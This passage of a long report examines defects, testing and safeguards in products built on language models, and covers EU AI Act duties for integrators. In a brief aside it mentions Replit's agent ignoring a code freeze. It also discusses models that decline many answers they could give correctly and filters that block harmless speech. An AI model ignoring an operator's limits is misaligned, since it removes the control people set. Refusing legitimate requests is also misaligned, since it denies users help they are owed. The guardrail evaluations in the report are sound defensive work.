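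The most common of the four defects, in 85 applications, was sending the model more text than it could accept. Quivr, which answers questions about a user's documents, sent the whole chat history with every new message. With long replies, it passed a limit of 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) after three or four rounds. Robby-chatbot put the entire text of a PDF into the prompt. A copy of *Le Petit Prince*, at more than 15,000 words, did not fit, so the software cut the text and the user got an answer based on only part of the book. Fifty volunteers were dissatisfied with about 63% of the Robby-chatbot answers they rated, but they did not rate a repaired version for comparison.

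The simplest fix is to keep only the latest messages, but this can discard important information. A shop's chat could lose a customer's report, made at the start, of a burning smell. The program can avoid this by keeping a short summary of the earlier conversation. Newer models accept far longer texts, so many of the 85 applications would probably no longer exceed the limit with the same inputs. However, Shao and colleagues warn that very long inputs can make answers less accurate.

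In 26 applications, the model's output did not suit the next step. When babyAGI updated its task list, the model often rearranged it, so the user saw the right tasks in the wrong order. The program could fix this by tracking each task's position itself. When another program has to read the output, as in h2oGPT's finance module, the user may see a crash instead. A crash at least reveals the problem, whereas a wrong value that the program can read can go unnoticed. There is no general fix because each program needs different checks.

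Some rarer defects destroy information. In eight applications, two pieces of stored text could receive the same identifier, so that one overwrote the other. One program, Webui, made the identifier from a document's topic labels. If a shop's chat worked this way, uploading the rules on unwanted goods under "returns" could erase the rules on faulty goods also filed under that label. The model could not then answer the kettle question correctly, and nobody would see an error message.

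### Risky settings in newer code

Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Code Smells*, examined a larger and partly newer collection. They ran an automatic detector on 692 open-source projects, including those from the earlier study. Programmers use "code smell" for a practice that works but invites trouble. The detector found at least one of nine such practices in 509 projects, or 73.55%. These were the five most common:

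| Practice | Projects | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Not fixing the model's version | 55% | An update by the supplier changes the answers |
| Not setting the temperature, which controls randomness | 44% | Answers vary with the supplier's default setting |
| Accepting free text where a program needs a set format | 44% | The next program misreads the reply |
| Not limiting length, time or cost | 42% | Replies become slow or expensive |
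| Giving no system prompt | 25% | The model lacks stable general instructions |

Not fixing the model version is a particular problem for testing. If the shop's program specifies a model family rather than a dated version, the supplier can replace the model overnight. Last month's test results may then no longer apply, even though the shop's code hasn't changed.

The detector also makes mistakes. It reads one file at a time, so it can miss a setting stored elsewhere in the project. In files that people had checked by hand, about 86% of its warnings were correct according to the detailed results, although the abstract gives 91%. Some of the advice depends on the model. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini doesn't let developers change the temperature.

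The problems are usually concentrated in a few files. The median affected project had 12 warnings in four files. A team can therefore fix many of them at once by sending every request through one piece of code that sets the version, the limits and the output format.

### Faults that tests and error messages miss

Finding a defect can be harder than fixing it. Tan, He and colleagues (2026) studied 146 defects from 105 code repositories and 16 agent systems in *LIDL*. In one, when users asked an agent called evo.ninja what it could do, it began a web search instead of describing itself. The symptom pointed to the code that chose between agents, but the cause was a missing prompt about the system's own abilities. In another, an error message pointed to a request to OpenAI, but the fault was in code that added an unsupported field to the request when no tool had returned anything. A developer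 who looks only where the error appears may change the wrong part of the system or blame the model.

The same input to a language model can produce different outputs, so a fault may disappear when a developer tries to reproduce it. In *When Agents Fail*, Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,268 forum posts and code samples about faulty agents into 11 types of bug. These include misread model output and badly built prompts, but also wrong settings, missing libraries and other faults that occur in any software.

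Connections to tools also cause faults. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, found 407 reports about the MCP connection itself among 3,282 bug reports from projects that offer tools through MCP. Most of these faults were in the setup of the server that offers the tools (27%), the tools themselves (32%) or the connection to the application that uses them (29%).

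The researchers also surveyed people who build such connections. Two-thirds had encountered faults in handling a tool's response, more than had encountered any other type. These faults can occur after the model has chosen the right tool and the tool has completed its task. In the kettle example, the order system might find the purchase date but return it in a form the chat program cannot read.

Even a large set of tests can miss faults that users notice. In *All Green, Still Broken*, Bilal and Mughal (2026) describe their own rental-search assistant, in which one language model screens listings and another drafts messages. They wrote 1,553 automated tests in six weeks and released a new version only if it passed all of them. Six faults still reached users, and none was a wrong answer from a model. In one, the buttons for choosing a budget did nothing.

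Two of the six affected only users in the second country that the assistant served. One user could not save a search because the program still applied a rule from the first country. These users got worse service although no model had treated them differently, so a paired test of the model would not have revealed the difference. The developers had always tested the product with their own accounts, which were in the first country.

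Bilal and Mughal then classified all 252 of the project's bug fixes and placed 110 of them (44%) at boundaries that a test of a single component cannot observe, such as the one between the server and the user's browser. The share is approximate because they sorted the fixes by keywords in the developers' notes, and it comes from a single application. As a remedy, they propose that before a release, someone go through the real product as a user in the country or language that the team tests least. This is cheap enough for most companies to copy.

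### Small errors over many steps

An agent may need many steps to handle one request. To process a refund, it might read the message, find the policy, look up the order, check the date and instruct the payment system. Suppose that a longer task has 20 steps, that each works 99% of the time, and that failures are independent. The chance that all 20 work is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

The agent therefore fails in almost one task in five, although each step looks nearly perfect in its own test. If each step worked 95% of the time, only 36% of tasks would succeed. For 99% of tasks to succeed, each step would need to work about 99.95% of the time.

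Real failures are rarely independent. An outdated policy document can spoil several steps of the same task, and when failures cluster like this, the same number of failures affects fewer tasks. If each step still works 99% of the time overall, between 80% and 99% of tasks would succeed, depending on how much the failures cluster, so the 82% for independent failures is close to the worst case. However, a step that works 99% of the time with correct input may do much worse when an earlier step passes it the wrong order number, so the builder needs to know how reliable each step is in actual use.

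Checks between steps can help a great deal. If the software corrected half of the errors at each step, each step would be 99.5% reliable and about 90% of tasks would succeed. Without such checks, an agent may repeat its mistakes. Godmode-GPT, one of the applications Shao and colleagues examined, lost track after three or four rounds and reran commands that had failed.

### Why a count of defects is not a count of harms

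Many defects hurt nobody. Shao and colleagues count unnecessary output as a defect, for example when a code-review program pads its reports with compliments. Other defects stop the program, which is annoying, but the user at least knows that something went wrong. Tan and colleagues cite a study of 1,026 defects in which about 32% caused crashes and 31% caused wrong behaviour. Wrong behaviour is probably more dangerous for users than a crash, because the program may still appear to work.

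A defect that harms nobody in one product could be serious in another. Losing the start of a conversation hardly matters in a chat about a children's book, but it could matter a lot if the user mentioned an allergy there. To measure a defect's harm, a builder could run the same realistic requests before and after fixing it, then count the wrong answers that disappear and assess how serious they were.

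The studies also don't show whether commercial products have more or fewer defects than open-source projects. About 40 of the 100 applications in the first study were less than a year old, and volunteers may have less time for testing than a company's staff. A bank or a hospital supplier might find more of these defects before release. But outsiders can inspect open-source code, unlike a company's private code, and can report and repair its faults.

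### How developers test without a fixed right answer

Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, interviewed 26 people at Microsoft who build products that use language models. For a survey, they also emailed 12,878 employees and received 332 responses, 182 of them about work with language models. Those who answered may not be typical, and a small company has far fewer specialists and tools than Microsoft.

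One interviewee said the hardest question had been "What is a bug?" An ordinary test compares a program's result with the one right result, but two good summaries of the same meeting may hardly share a sentence. About 43% of respondents had used tests that accept a range of answers, for example by measuring how similar a reply is to a known good one. About half had used another language model to judge replies against written criteria for qualities such as fluency. Interviewees found these judges inconsistent, and some teams used them even where an exact check would have been better, such as when testing whether generated code followed the rules of its programming language.

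People still do much of the work, and 77% of respondents reported manual effort. Some engineers also had to rethink what counts as a successful test. One interviewee said colleagues expected every case to pass, as in an ordinary software test, although 63 failures on a benchmark might simply show the system's limits. Whether failures are acceptable depends on what they are, since a single instruction to switch a smoking kettle back on is unacceptable even in a support chat where 63 clumsy sentences may be tolerable.

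All the teams released new features to a small group first, often the company's own staff. After the wider release, privacy rules usually kept developers from reading customers' conversations, so they relied on indirect signs, such as ratings, whether users kept the generated text, and how often the model apologised. Developers can tell from these signs that users are annoyed, but will probably miss wrong answers that users believe.

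### What developers consider their job

The interviews contain less about what developers feel responsible for. Nahar and colleagues write that practitioners often treat "responsible AI", the industry's term for work on matters such as fairness and safety, as a secondary priority when they already have too much to do. At Microsoft, every team needs approval from an internal Deployment Safety Board before it releases a feature that uses a language model, and again after a major change such as a new model. Even so, only 56% of respondents reported safety evaluations and 40% reported bias evaluations. Some of the others may have relied on specialists elsewhere in the company.

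Developers also leave some of the protection to the model supplier. One interviewee described three layers: the model's own training, the instructions in the system prompt, and a filter on inputs and outputs. Nahar and colleagues consider only the filter a real guardrail and warn that treating the other two as guardrails creates a false sense of security. A supplier trains its model for a very broad public, not specifically for one product's users, such as the small children who talk to FoloToy's teddy bear.

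Changing models creates more work, and about 40% of respondents reported problems with it. One interviewee said that after a change of model or prompt, "you have to go through everything again." An integrator that skips this step assumes the new model will behave like the old one in its product, and the supplier has probably never tested that.

### What each company can see

Even a conscientious developer may lack the information to judge a risk. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company can't see the others involved in its product. A company generally knows its direct suppliers and customers, and perhaps theirs, but often nobody further away. In the kettle example, the shop knows the integrator and may know whose model it uses, but probably doesn't know who supplied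 the training data. The model developer may not know that the shop exists.

Assessing a risk requires knowing about both ends of this chain. The model developer knows how it trained and tested the model but not what every customer does with it, while the shop knows its customers and policies but can't inspect the model. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no company knows or controls enough to assess the risks reliably. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that companies probably keep knowledge of risks to themselves for commercial reasons. Some risks also arise only when several companies' technologies interact, so they can remain even if each part passes its own supplier's tests.

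Neumann and colleagues, who found in an experiment that output was more biased when group information was in the system prompt, point out that each company in the chain can add instructions to it but sees only its own. An integrator may tell the model to keep replies short, while the shop tells it to explain customers' rights in full. If the chat then leaves out the deadline for returning the kettle, neither company may realise why.

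Model updates can cause similar trouble. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Supply Chains* that a change to a model can break products that depend on it, and that the companies that make those products may be unable to reverse the effect. A company can protect its product by staying on one version of the model, but only as long as the supplier keeps that version available.

Outsiders can't easily trace the connections between the companies behind an AI product. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) collected more than 13,000 public documents and identified about 9,700 organisations that build, supply or use AI, or have other ties to the industry. Their map leaves out private deals and is most complete around the large model developers, where they began their search. Someone harmed by a small shop's chatbot might therefore be unable to use the map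 to find out which companies built the chatbot.

Cobbe and colleagues suggest that suppliers ask new customers what they intend to use a model for, much as banks check new clients. Suppliers would see only one or two steps further along the supply chain, but that can be enough to prevent harm. The charity NEDA was only one step from Cass, yet its chief executive said nobody had told the charity about the generative AI in Tessa.

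## Tests of the safeguards integrators use

### Deciding whether to use a model

A company can avoid a language model's errors by leaving the model out. The shop's returns page could have three buttons, for unwanted, faulty and damaged goods, each showing the matching rule. Such a page won't show a made-up deadline, but it doesn't help a customer whose problem fits none of the buttons. The shop could test whether a chatbot works better by offering each version to half of its customers. The British health trial made a similar comparison, and its chatbots did not improve people's choice of care.

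### Foreseeing harms

A team that does use a model can try to anticipate whom the model might harm. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested Farsight, a tool that helps builders do this while they write a prompt. Farsight shows news stories about AI incidents relevant to the planned product. It also has a language model suggest possible uses, affected people and harms, which the builder can edit.

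The 42 participants, who had all built prototypes with AI, first listed the possible harms of an email summariser without help. They then practised on a filter for toxic comments in three groups of 14, one using Farsight, one a simpler version of it and one a written guide. Finally, they listed the possible harms of an article summariser, again without help. The Farsight group named an average of 2.4 more harms than the first time, and the group with the simpler version named 3.0 more. The group with the written guide did not improve. Farsight users also thought more about people who would never use the product.

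The lists of harms were longer, but the harms' average ratings for likelihood and severity did not change significantly. The raters did not know which tool each participant had used. They hardly agreed with one another, so an improvement could easily have gone undetected.

Later tools build on this work. *AI LEGO* (2025) adds a checklist for each stage of development and is meant for team members who don't write code. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) ranks 2,034 past incidents by how closely they match a new product in wording and in eight other respects, such as technology and field of use. For a digital wallet, it picked a case in which chatbot users could see each other's private conversations, while a search based on wording alone picked a dispute about training images. After using RiskLens, 21 participants rated their own plans for assessing risk higher on all 11 scales. However,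 the study had no control group, and people might well rate a second draft higher even without the tool.

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues checked whether participants later built safer products. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) also points out that volunteers for such studies may care more about harm than most developers do. The benefit for a team that sees no risk in its product is therefore uncertain.

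### Retrieval and exact lookup

Retrieval helps only if the search finds the right text. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, had 18 medical experts assess a typical system on 200 questions. The search returned 16 passages per question, but only 22% of them contained something the answer needed, and for 31% of the questions none did. GPT-4o's factuality score fell from 68% without retrieval to 62% with it. When the search missed the evidence for an important fact, the models also became more likely to leave that fact out.

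The researchers then improved the search queries and filtered out irrelevant passages. On medical exam questions, all nine models they tested did better with this version than with ordinary retrieval, but the two strongest did no better than without retrieval. Even with a strong model, the shop would still need retrieval for its own returns policy.

A small, reliable source can reduce errors much more. Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, asked chatbots 62 questions in Japanese about cancer. Without retrieval, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 hallucinated in about 40% of their answers. When GPT-4 could use only the website of Japan's National Cancer Center, it did not hallucinate, but it answered only 22 of the 31 questions that the website covered. GPT-3.5 answered 30 of them and hallucinated in two. Both models correctly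 declined the 31 questions that the website didn't cover. When GPT-4 searched Google instead, it answered 16 of those and hallucinated in six. These models are old, but integrators still have to choose between more answers and fewer errors.

Retrieval can also leave many errors in a working product. *K-FinHallu* (2026) describes a field test of a Korean financial chatbot. Staff assessed 2,265 answers and flagged 960 for errors of any kind. Experts examined 434 of these and found hallucinations in 224 (51.6%). If the same share applies to all 960, about 495 of the 2,265 answers (21.9%) contained hallucinations.

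Exact lookup avoids retrieving passages that are similar but irrelevant. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, had the open model Qwen3-14B check 213 prescriptions from a Chinese teaching hospital. The software used each drug's code to find its official leaflet and added the relevant text to the prompt. This reduced the share of prescriptions with a hallucination from 19.7% to 4.7%. The remaining errors show that a model can still make mistakes when it has the right text. The software was supposed to send drugs without a match to a pharmacist, but the study did not test this because every drug in the sample had a match.

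The model also raised false alarms about 15 of the 151 sound prescriptions. The two junior pharmacists who reviewed its alerts dismissed most of these. With the model's help, they missed one of 62 faulty prescriptions, compared with 28 when they worked alone, and needed 1.1 minutes per prescription instead of 2.3, not counting the model's processing time. This result is much better than the hiring experiment's, possibly because each alert came with leaflet text that the pharmacist could check. None of the prescriptions contained a dangerous drug interaction, so the study can't show whether the system would catch one.

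### Checking an answer before sending it

Ordinary software can check some answers exactly, for example by rejecting a product code that isn't in the catalogue or a refund larger than the price paid. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) includes among its remedies for unreadable output a mode, available in some models, that guarantees a set format. This would prevent "forty dollars" where the payment system needs 40.00. But 40.00 may still be the wrong amount, which the software can detect only by comparing it with the order.

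Free text is harder to check because another model usually has to judge whether the sources support it. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested programs that delete, replace or rewrite unsupported claims, and used three language models to judge the results. With Qwen as the judge, rewriting appeared to reduce the share of answers with hallucinations by 28 percentage points. The reduction was 21 points with Llama and only 1.5 with Gemma. A company that relied on a single judge could therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate the benefit.

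Deleting claims left fewer hallucinations than rewriting them, but it also removed correct details. Replacing claims with sentences from the source could make an answer useless. In one case, the program replaced a claim about ambiance with a sentence about the menu.

### Declining when unsure

A model can avoid errors by declining to answer, but it may also withhold many correct answers. *FinCutBench* (2026) gave models 1,800 multiple-choice questions about finance, three times each. When GPT-6 Astra had to choose an answer, it was right 53.8% of the time. When it could also say "I don't know", it did so 96.4% of the time, and 98.4% of the answers it did give were right. Over 5,400 responses, this option prevented almost 2,500 wrong answers but also withheld about 2,700 right ones. Random guesses among four options would be right only 25% of the time, so the model declined many questions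 it knew something about.

Kalai and colleagues proposed controlling this trade-off by telling the model how confident it must be before it answers. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tested this on open models. Raising the confidence threshold from 50% to 90% should have made the models decline more often, but with the original wording they declined 5.5 percentage points less often. Giving them a set reply for declining had a much larger effect, but even then changing the threshold made little difference. A bot that often declines may therefore not be following the threshold its builder set.

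Training a model to decline doesn't remove the trade-off either. *DeclineCraft* (2026) found that models trained this way declined more often but did not achieve a better balance. Small models that fill in forms can even learn to decline whenever they have the option. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) notes that this improves their fairness scores but leaves the fields empty.

Refusals can also affect some groups more than others. In *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), Google's Gemma-3 gave evasive replies to 28.6% of requests when the user's profile listed them as Black and 20.0% when it listed them as white. When dialect was the only sign of the user's race, the rates were 5.3% and 4.3%. A test for explicit refusals alone would have found 38 of the 1,743 cases in which the model didn't comply.

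### Guardrails and false alarms

In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether guardrails would have caught real failures. The researchers, who work for the AI testing company Giskard, collected 68 conversations in which a chatbot had publicly misbehaved. They also wrote a harmless version of each by changing only the chatbot's replies. The table shows how many conversations of each kind some of the guardrails flagged.

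| System | Harmful conversations flagged, out of 68 | Harmless conversations flagged, out of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 29 | 12 |
| Lakera | 38 | 33 |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a judge | 60 | 3 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 61 | 5 |

The paper reports a false positive rate of 40% for LLM Guard, but this is the 35 false alarms divided by all 87 conversations that the system flagged. As a share of the 68 harmless conversations, the rate is 51%.

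The general-purpose models did best, but they had the advantage of instructions that included a list of hazards the researchers had drawn up from these same incidents. Using a large model as a judge also adds cost and delay to every reply. Many of the specialised filters are designed to detect content such as violence or insults, but more than a third of the incidents involved misinformation, which a filter can't identify without access to the facts.

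Even a low false alarm rate can cause trouble when most conversations are harmless. Suppose the shop has 100,000 conversations, 1,000 of them harmful. At the rates in the table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would catch about 880 of the harmful ones but also flag about 4,400 harmless ones, so about five out of six alarms would be false. The real number of false alarms might be lower, since many of the harmless test conversations still contained a sensitive question from the user. An interviewee at Microsoft told Nahar and colleagues that a customer had complained in a public post about a feature that blocked too much.

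False alarms can also depend on how people write. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested filters that check the text prompts for image generators. One blocked harmless prompts in Chicano English 28 percentage points more often than prompts in standard American English. An integrator who tests a filter only with standard English would not notice this difference.

Differences in error rates between groups can come partly from differences in the test sentences. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), a GLM model wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people as hateful, but at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 false alarms about Black people involved slurs that members of the group use among themselves, and the test included such sentences only for some groups. The gap shrank considerably when the researchers compared the same sentences across groups.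 The model may have reacted mainly to the slurs, but a filter that did the same would still block some people's ordinary speech.

### Limits on actions

A limit on what an agent can do works even if the model makes a mistake, as long as ordinary software enforces it. If the shop's $20 limit on credits is only a sentence in the system prompt, the agent may ignore it, as Replit's agent ignored a code freeze. If the payment system instead rejects any credit above $20 and stops after 100 credits a day, the agent can't give away more than $2,000 a day. However, customers who are owed more have to wait for a person, and the limit doesn't help customers whom the agent wrongly turns away.

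A company can also give an agent read-only access, require approval for deletions and keep backups where the agent can't reach them. However, a person who has to approve every small action may stop reading the requests. Accidents such as the one at PocketOS show what a particular limit could have prevented, but not how much harm such limits prevent across many products.

### Escalation

Escalation works only if the software recognises that a case needs a person and someone is available. The software can easily miss such a case, as the unreliable crisis banner in ChatGPT Health showed. The shop could add a rule that sends any message containing "smoke" or "burning" to staff. This would catch some reports that the model misses, but it would also send staff harmless messages, such as a question about a smoke-grey kettle.

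Escalation also takes staff time. If the chat hands over 20% of 100,000 requests and each takes six minutes, staff need 2,000 hours to answer them. Customers wait longer when there are too few staff, so the shop has to put urgent cases first. Otherwise a parent whose child has been scalded could wait behind people asking about colours.

### Monitoring and repair

Of the Microsoft staff who answered questions about language models, 44% had used extensive guardrails and 36% had used automatic alerts. Nearly all who had used these measures were satisfied with them, but Nahar and colleagues did not test whether either one reduced errors. About a quarter of respondents had used a second model to grade conversations that privacy rules kept them from reading. One team showed users the model's grades and asked whether they agreed, which can reveal where the grading is wrong.

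A company needs to check random samples of answers where privacy rules allow it. It also needs a simple way for users to report errors, and a log of which model, prompt and documents produced each answer. Staff can then look for other customers who received the same wrong answer and correct any records it affected.

Le Jeune and colleagues found that 69% of the public failures they reviewed led to no change in the product, 19% to a patch and 12% to a shutdown. These figures are based on public reports, so some companies may have fixed problems without saying so.

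A fault can also return after developers fix it. In the rental-search assistant that Bilal and Mughal studied, the same fault reached users twice. The tests missed it because they did not run a real browser, the only place where it was visible. The developers then added an automatic check that blocks a new version if the fault returns.

### What a clean release test can show

Before release, the shop might try its chat on 300 requests that represent what customers normally ask. Suppose it finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

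(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

The true failure rate could therefore still be as high as about 1%, or 1,000 failures in 100,000 requests. When no test fails, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests. The shop would need about 3,000 tests without a failure to lower the limit to 0.1%, and 30,000 to lower it to 0.01%. A single failure in 300 tests would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

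The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and have the same mix of requests as real use. Three hundred rewordings of ten questions provide much less evidence than 300 different questions.

A good overall result can also hide a problem in a small group. If 5% of customers write in a second language, a representative set of 300 requests contains about 15 of theirs. Fifteen passes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 18%. If the chat got 11.5% of these requests wrong, as in the earlier example, all 15 would still pass about one time in six. To get the same assurance for this group as for customers overall, the shop needs about 300 tests from this group alone.

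The shop should also count failures by severity. Dangerous situations are rare, so a representative sample contains few of them, and testing them directly is more efficient. Suppose 200 of every 100,000 requests report smoke or a burning smell. If the chat passes 300 varied tests of such requests, its failure rate on such requests is at most about 1%, or two dangerous answers per 100,000 requests of all kinds.

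### When the supplier changes the model

Test results apply to a particular model, which may not be available for long. According to *AI Assurance* (2026), suppliers retire versions within 12 to 18 months of general release. The replacement may be better on average but worse at something the product needs.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured such changes from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and then to GPT-5.6 Sol. They gave each model 900 test questions 50 times to tell real changes from random variation. They counted performance on a question as reliably worse if the success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was statistically significant.

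GPT-5.5's average score on a test of following instructions was 1.9 points higher than GPT-5.4's. It was reliably better on 11.3% of the questions but reliably worse on 8.3%. The next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 under strict marking, but almost the same when the marking ignored small differences in format. Such differences could break a program that needs an exact format, even though a person reading the replies might hardly notice them.

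In *Prompt Migration*, Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) describe how model changes affected their company's product, Tursio, which answers questions by searching business databases. Tursio passed all of its tests with GPT-4-32k. With the same prompts, it passed 98% with GPT-4.1 and 97.3% with GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.5-preview sometimes added messages that the software couldn't read, and both newer models could misread a column called TIMES_LATE. Rewriting the prompts raised the pass rate with GPT-4.1 to 100%.

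This comparison somewhat favours the old model, because the company had developed its prompts for it. The score also returned to 100% on tests whose failures the developers had already studied, so they put together 110 further questions for future changes of model. They may not get much time for such work, since OpenAI announced the shutdown of GPT-4.5-preview only three months in advance.

Results can also change while the model's name stays the same. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one of them the next day. The suspected cause in the paper is an unannounced change by the supplier, but random variation could also explain a single failure.

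*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends that integrators use a fixed model version, rerun their tests before any change, and regularly repeat a few characteristic cases to detect unannounced changes. The shop should also compare old and new results question by question, because a better average could hide a new failure on questions about burning kettles.

### A refund bot that quotes from an approved table

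Suppose the shop builds a bot that may quote its refund policy only from an approved table and must pass everything else to staff. Each row covers one situation, such as an unwanted product or one that becomes faulty within a year. The row contains the exact text for the customer, including any deadline for returning the product.

A simple rule sends any message that mentions smoke, burning or injury to staff. For other messages, the model chooses a row number or "none". The software checks that the row exists and that it fits the purchase date in the order database. If any check fails, the software passes the conversation to staff. Otherwise, it displays the approved text word for word. The bot has no access to the payment system.

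| Failure | Can it still happen? |
|---|---|
| The bot invents a rule, as Cursor's did | No, because it can display only approved text |
| It omits the 14-day limit for posting the kettle back | Only if the table omits it |
| It gives an unauthorised credit | No, because it can't make payments |
| It produces an unreadable reply | No, because an invalid row number goes to staff |
| It chooses the wrong row | Yes |
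| It quotes an outdated policy | Yes, and every customer who asks gets the same error |
| It misses a danger described in unexpected words | Yes |
| It serves second-language customers worse | Yes, if it chooses wrong rows for them more often |
| A customer waits too long for staff | Yes, and more often than before |

Choosing the wrong row is probably the most important remaining problem for the customer with the broken kettle. The prescription system could look up a drug by its code, but a customer's message has no code, so the model has to interpret it. If the customer writes only "I want to return my kettle", the 30-day rule for unwanted goods looks right. The bot could reduce this risk by showing the row's title, "Products you no longer want", above the answer, with a button for "My product is faulty". The customer could then correct the mistake without knowing the policy.

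The remedy for an outdated table is to make one person responsible for it and to have the website take its text from the same table. Air Canada's website and chatbot could not have contradicted each other if both had used a single source.

The shop can estimate whether the design is worthwhile, as in this example with invented figures. Suppose the bot answers 60,000 of 100,000 requests and chooses the wrong row for 1% of them, or 600. Staff answer the other 40,000 and get 0.5% wrong, or 200. The total is 800 wrong answers, compared with 2,000 from the original chat. But at six minutes per request, staff need 4,000 hours. The estimate also leaves out customers who give up while they wait.

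The shop should also compare this bot with the three buttons on its returns page. Both show the same approved text, so the model is useful only if it finds the right row more often than customers do by themselves, or helps customers who wouldn't use the buttons.

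## What laws, courts and contracts require of integrators

Even a refund bot that quotes from an approved table can choose the wrong row. Who bears the resulting loss depends on the country, the kind of harm and the contracts between the companies involved.

### Roles under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* defines a deployer as anyone "using an AI system under its authority" for more than personal purposes. In the kettle example, the integrator that sells the chat is the provider and the shop is the deployer. A shop that built its own chat on a rented model would be both.

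The model developer has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model, such as giving integrators technical documentation. An integrator doesn't take on these duties by writing a system prompt. It is less clear whether it does so by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on the integrator's own examples. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Act doesn't specify who is then responsible. European Commission guidelines treat the integrator as a model provider if its changes used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original, a threshold few integrators come anywhere near.

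A company can also become the provider of a system that someone else built. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, an official edition of the amended text, this happens when the company puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose such as hiring. An employer that set up a general chatbot to reject job applicants could therefore become its provider.

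The original provider then has to help the new one, for example by disclosing known limitations and failure modes and by giving access for testing. But it doesn't have to help if it has clearly specified that its system must not become high-risk. An employer whose supplier includes this restriction in its terms could therefore have all of a provider's duties but little of the information it needs to fulfil them.

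Companies that supply a model or tool for a high-risk system must also agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and help they will give. Free, open-source tools are exempt, unless they are general-purpose models. These agreements could let the integrator, at least, see a little further along its supply chain.

### Which duties apply now

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed much of the AI Act because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

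| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | August 2, 2026 |
| Marking generated content so that software can detect it | August 2, 2026, or December 2, 2026 for systems already on the market |
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

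The first duty covers most support chats and falls on the provider, though Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* says deployers may need to cooperate to make the notice work. The duty has an exception for obvious uses of AI, but Reed Smith's *Always read the label* advises companies to assume that help-desk assistants don't qualify. Human review of the replies doesn't remove the duty by itself. A support bot that signed its emails "Sam", as Cursor's did, would now need a clear notice in the EU.

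This rule doesn't require the answer to be right. The shop's chatbot could disclose that it is an AI, give the wrong refund deadline and still comply. The wrong deadline would be a matter for consumer and contract law.

High-risk uses bring much heavier duties. The provider must manage risks, keep technical documentation, design the system for human oversight and make it suitably accurate. It must also complete a conformity assessment before sale and correct faults afterwards, according to EdLaw's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. Deployers must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and suspend its use if a risk appears, according to Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024). Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them.

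Software that filters job applications is on the high-risk list, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems* explains that, under the Commission's draft of May 2026, human involvement does not change a system's classification, so the software stays on the list even if a recruiter approves the results. This rule fits the hiring experiment, in which people mostly followed the biased advice.

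The Omnibus also makes bias easier to measure. It allows deployers, and providers of systems that are not high-risk, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity if this is strictly necessary to find and correct serious bias, but it doesn't require them to look for bias.

Older systems are exempt from the high-risk duties until their design changes significantly. For hiring tools, the exemption covers those that reach the market before December 2, 2027. Tools meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. An integrator will want to know whether a new underlying model counts as a significant change. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the related question of what makes a modification "substantial", according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

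### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

Breaking the AI Act can lead to fines, but the Act doesn't entitle an injured person to compensation. The main EU law on compensation is the *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). It covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Member states must write it into national law by the same date, and residents of a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on older rules for a while.

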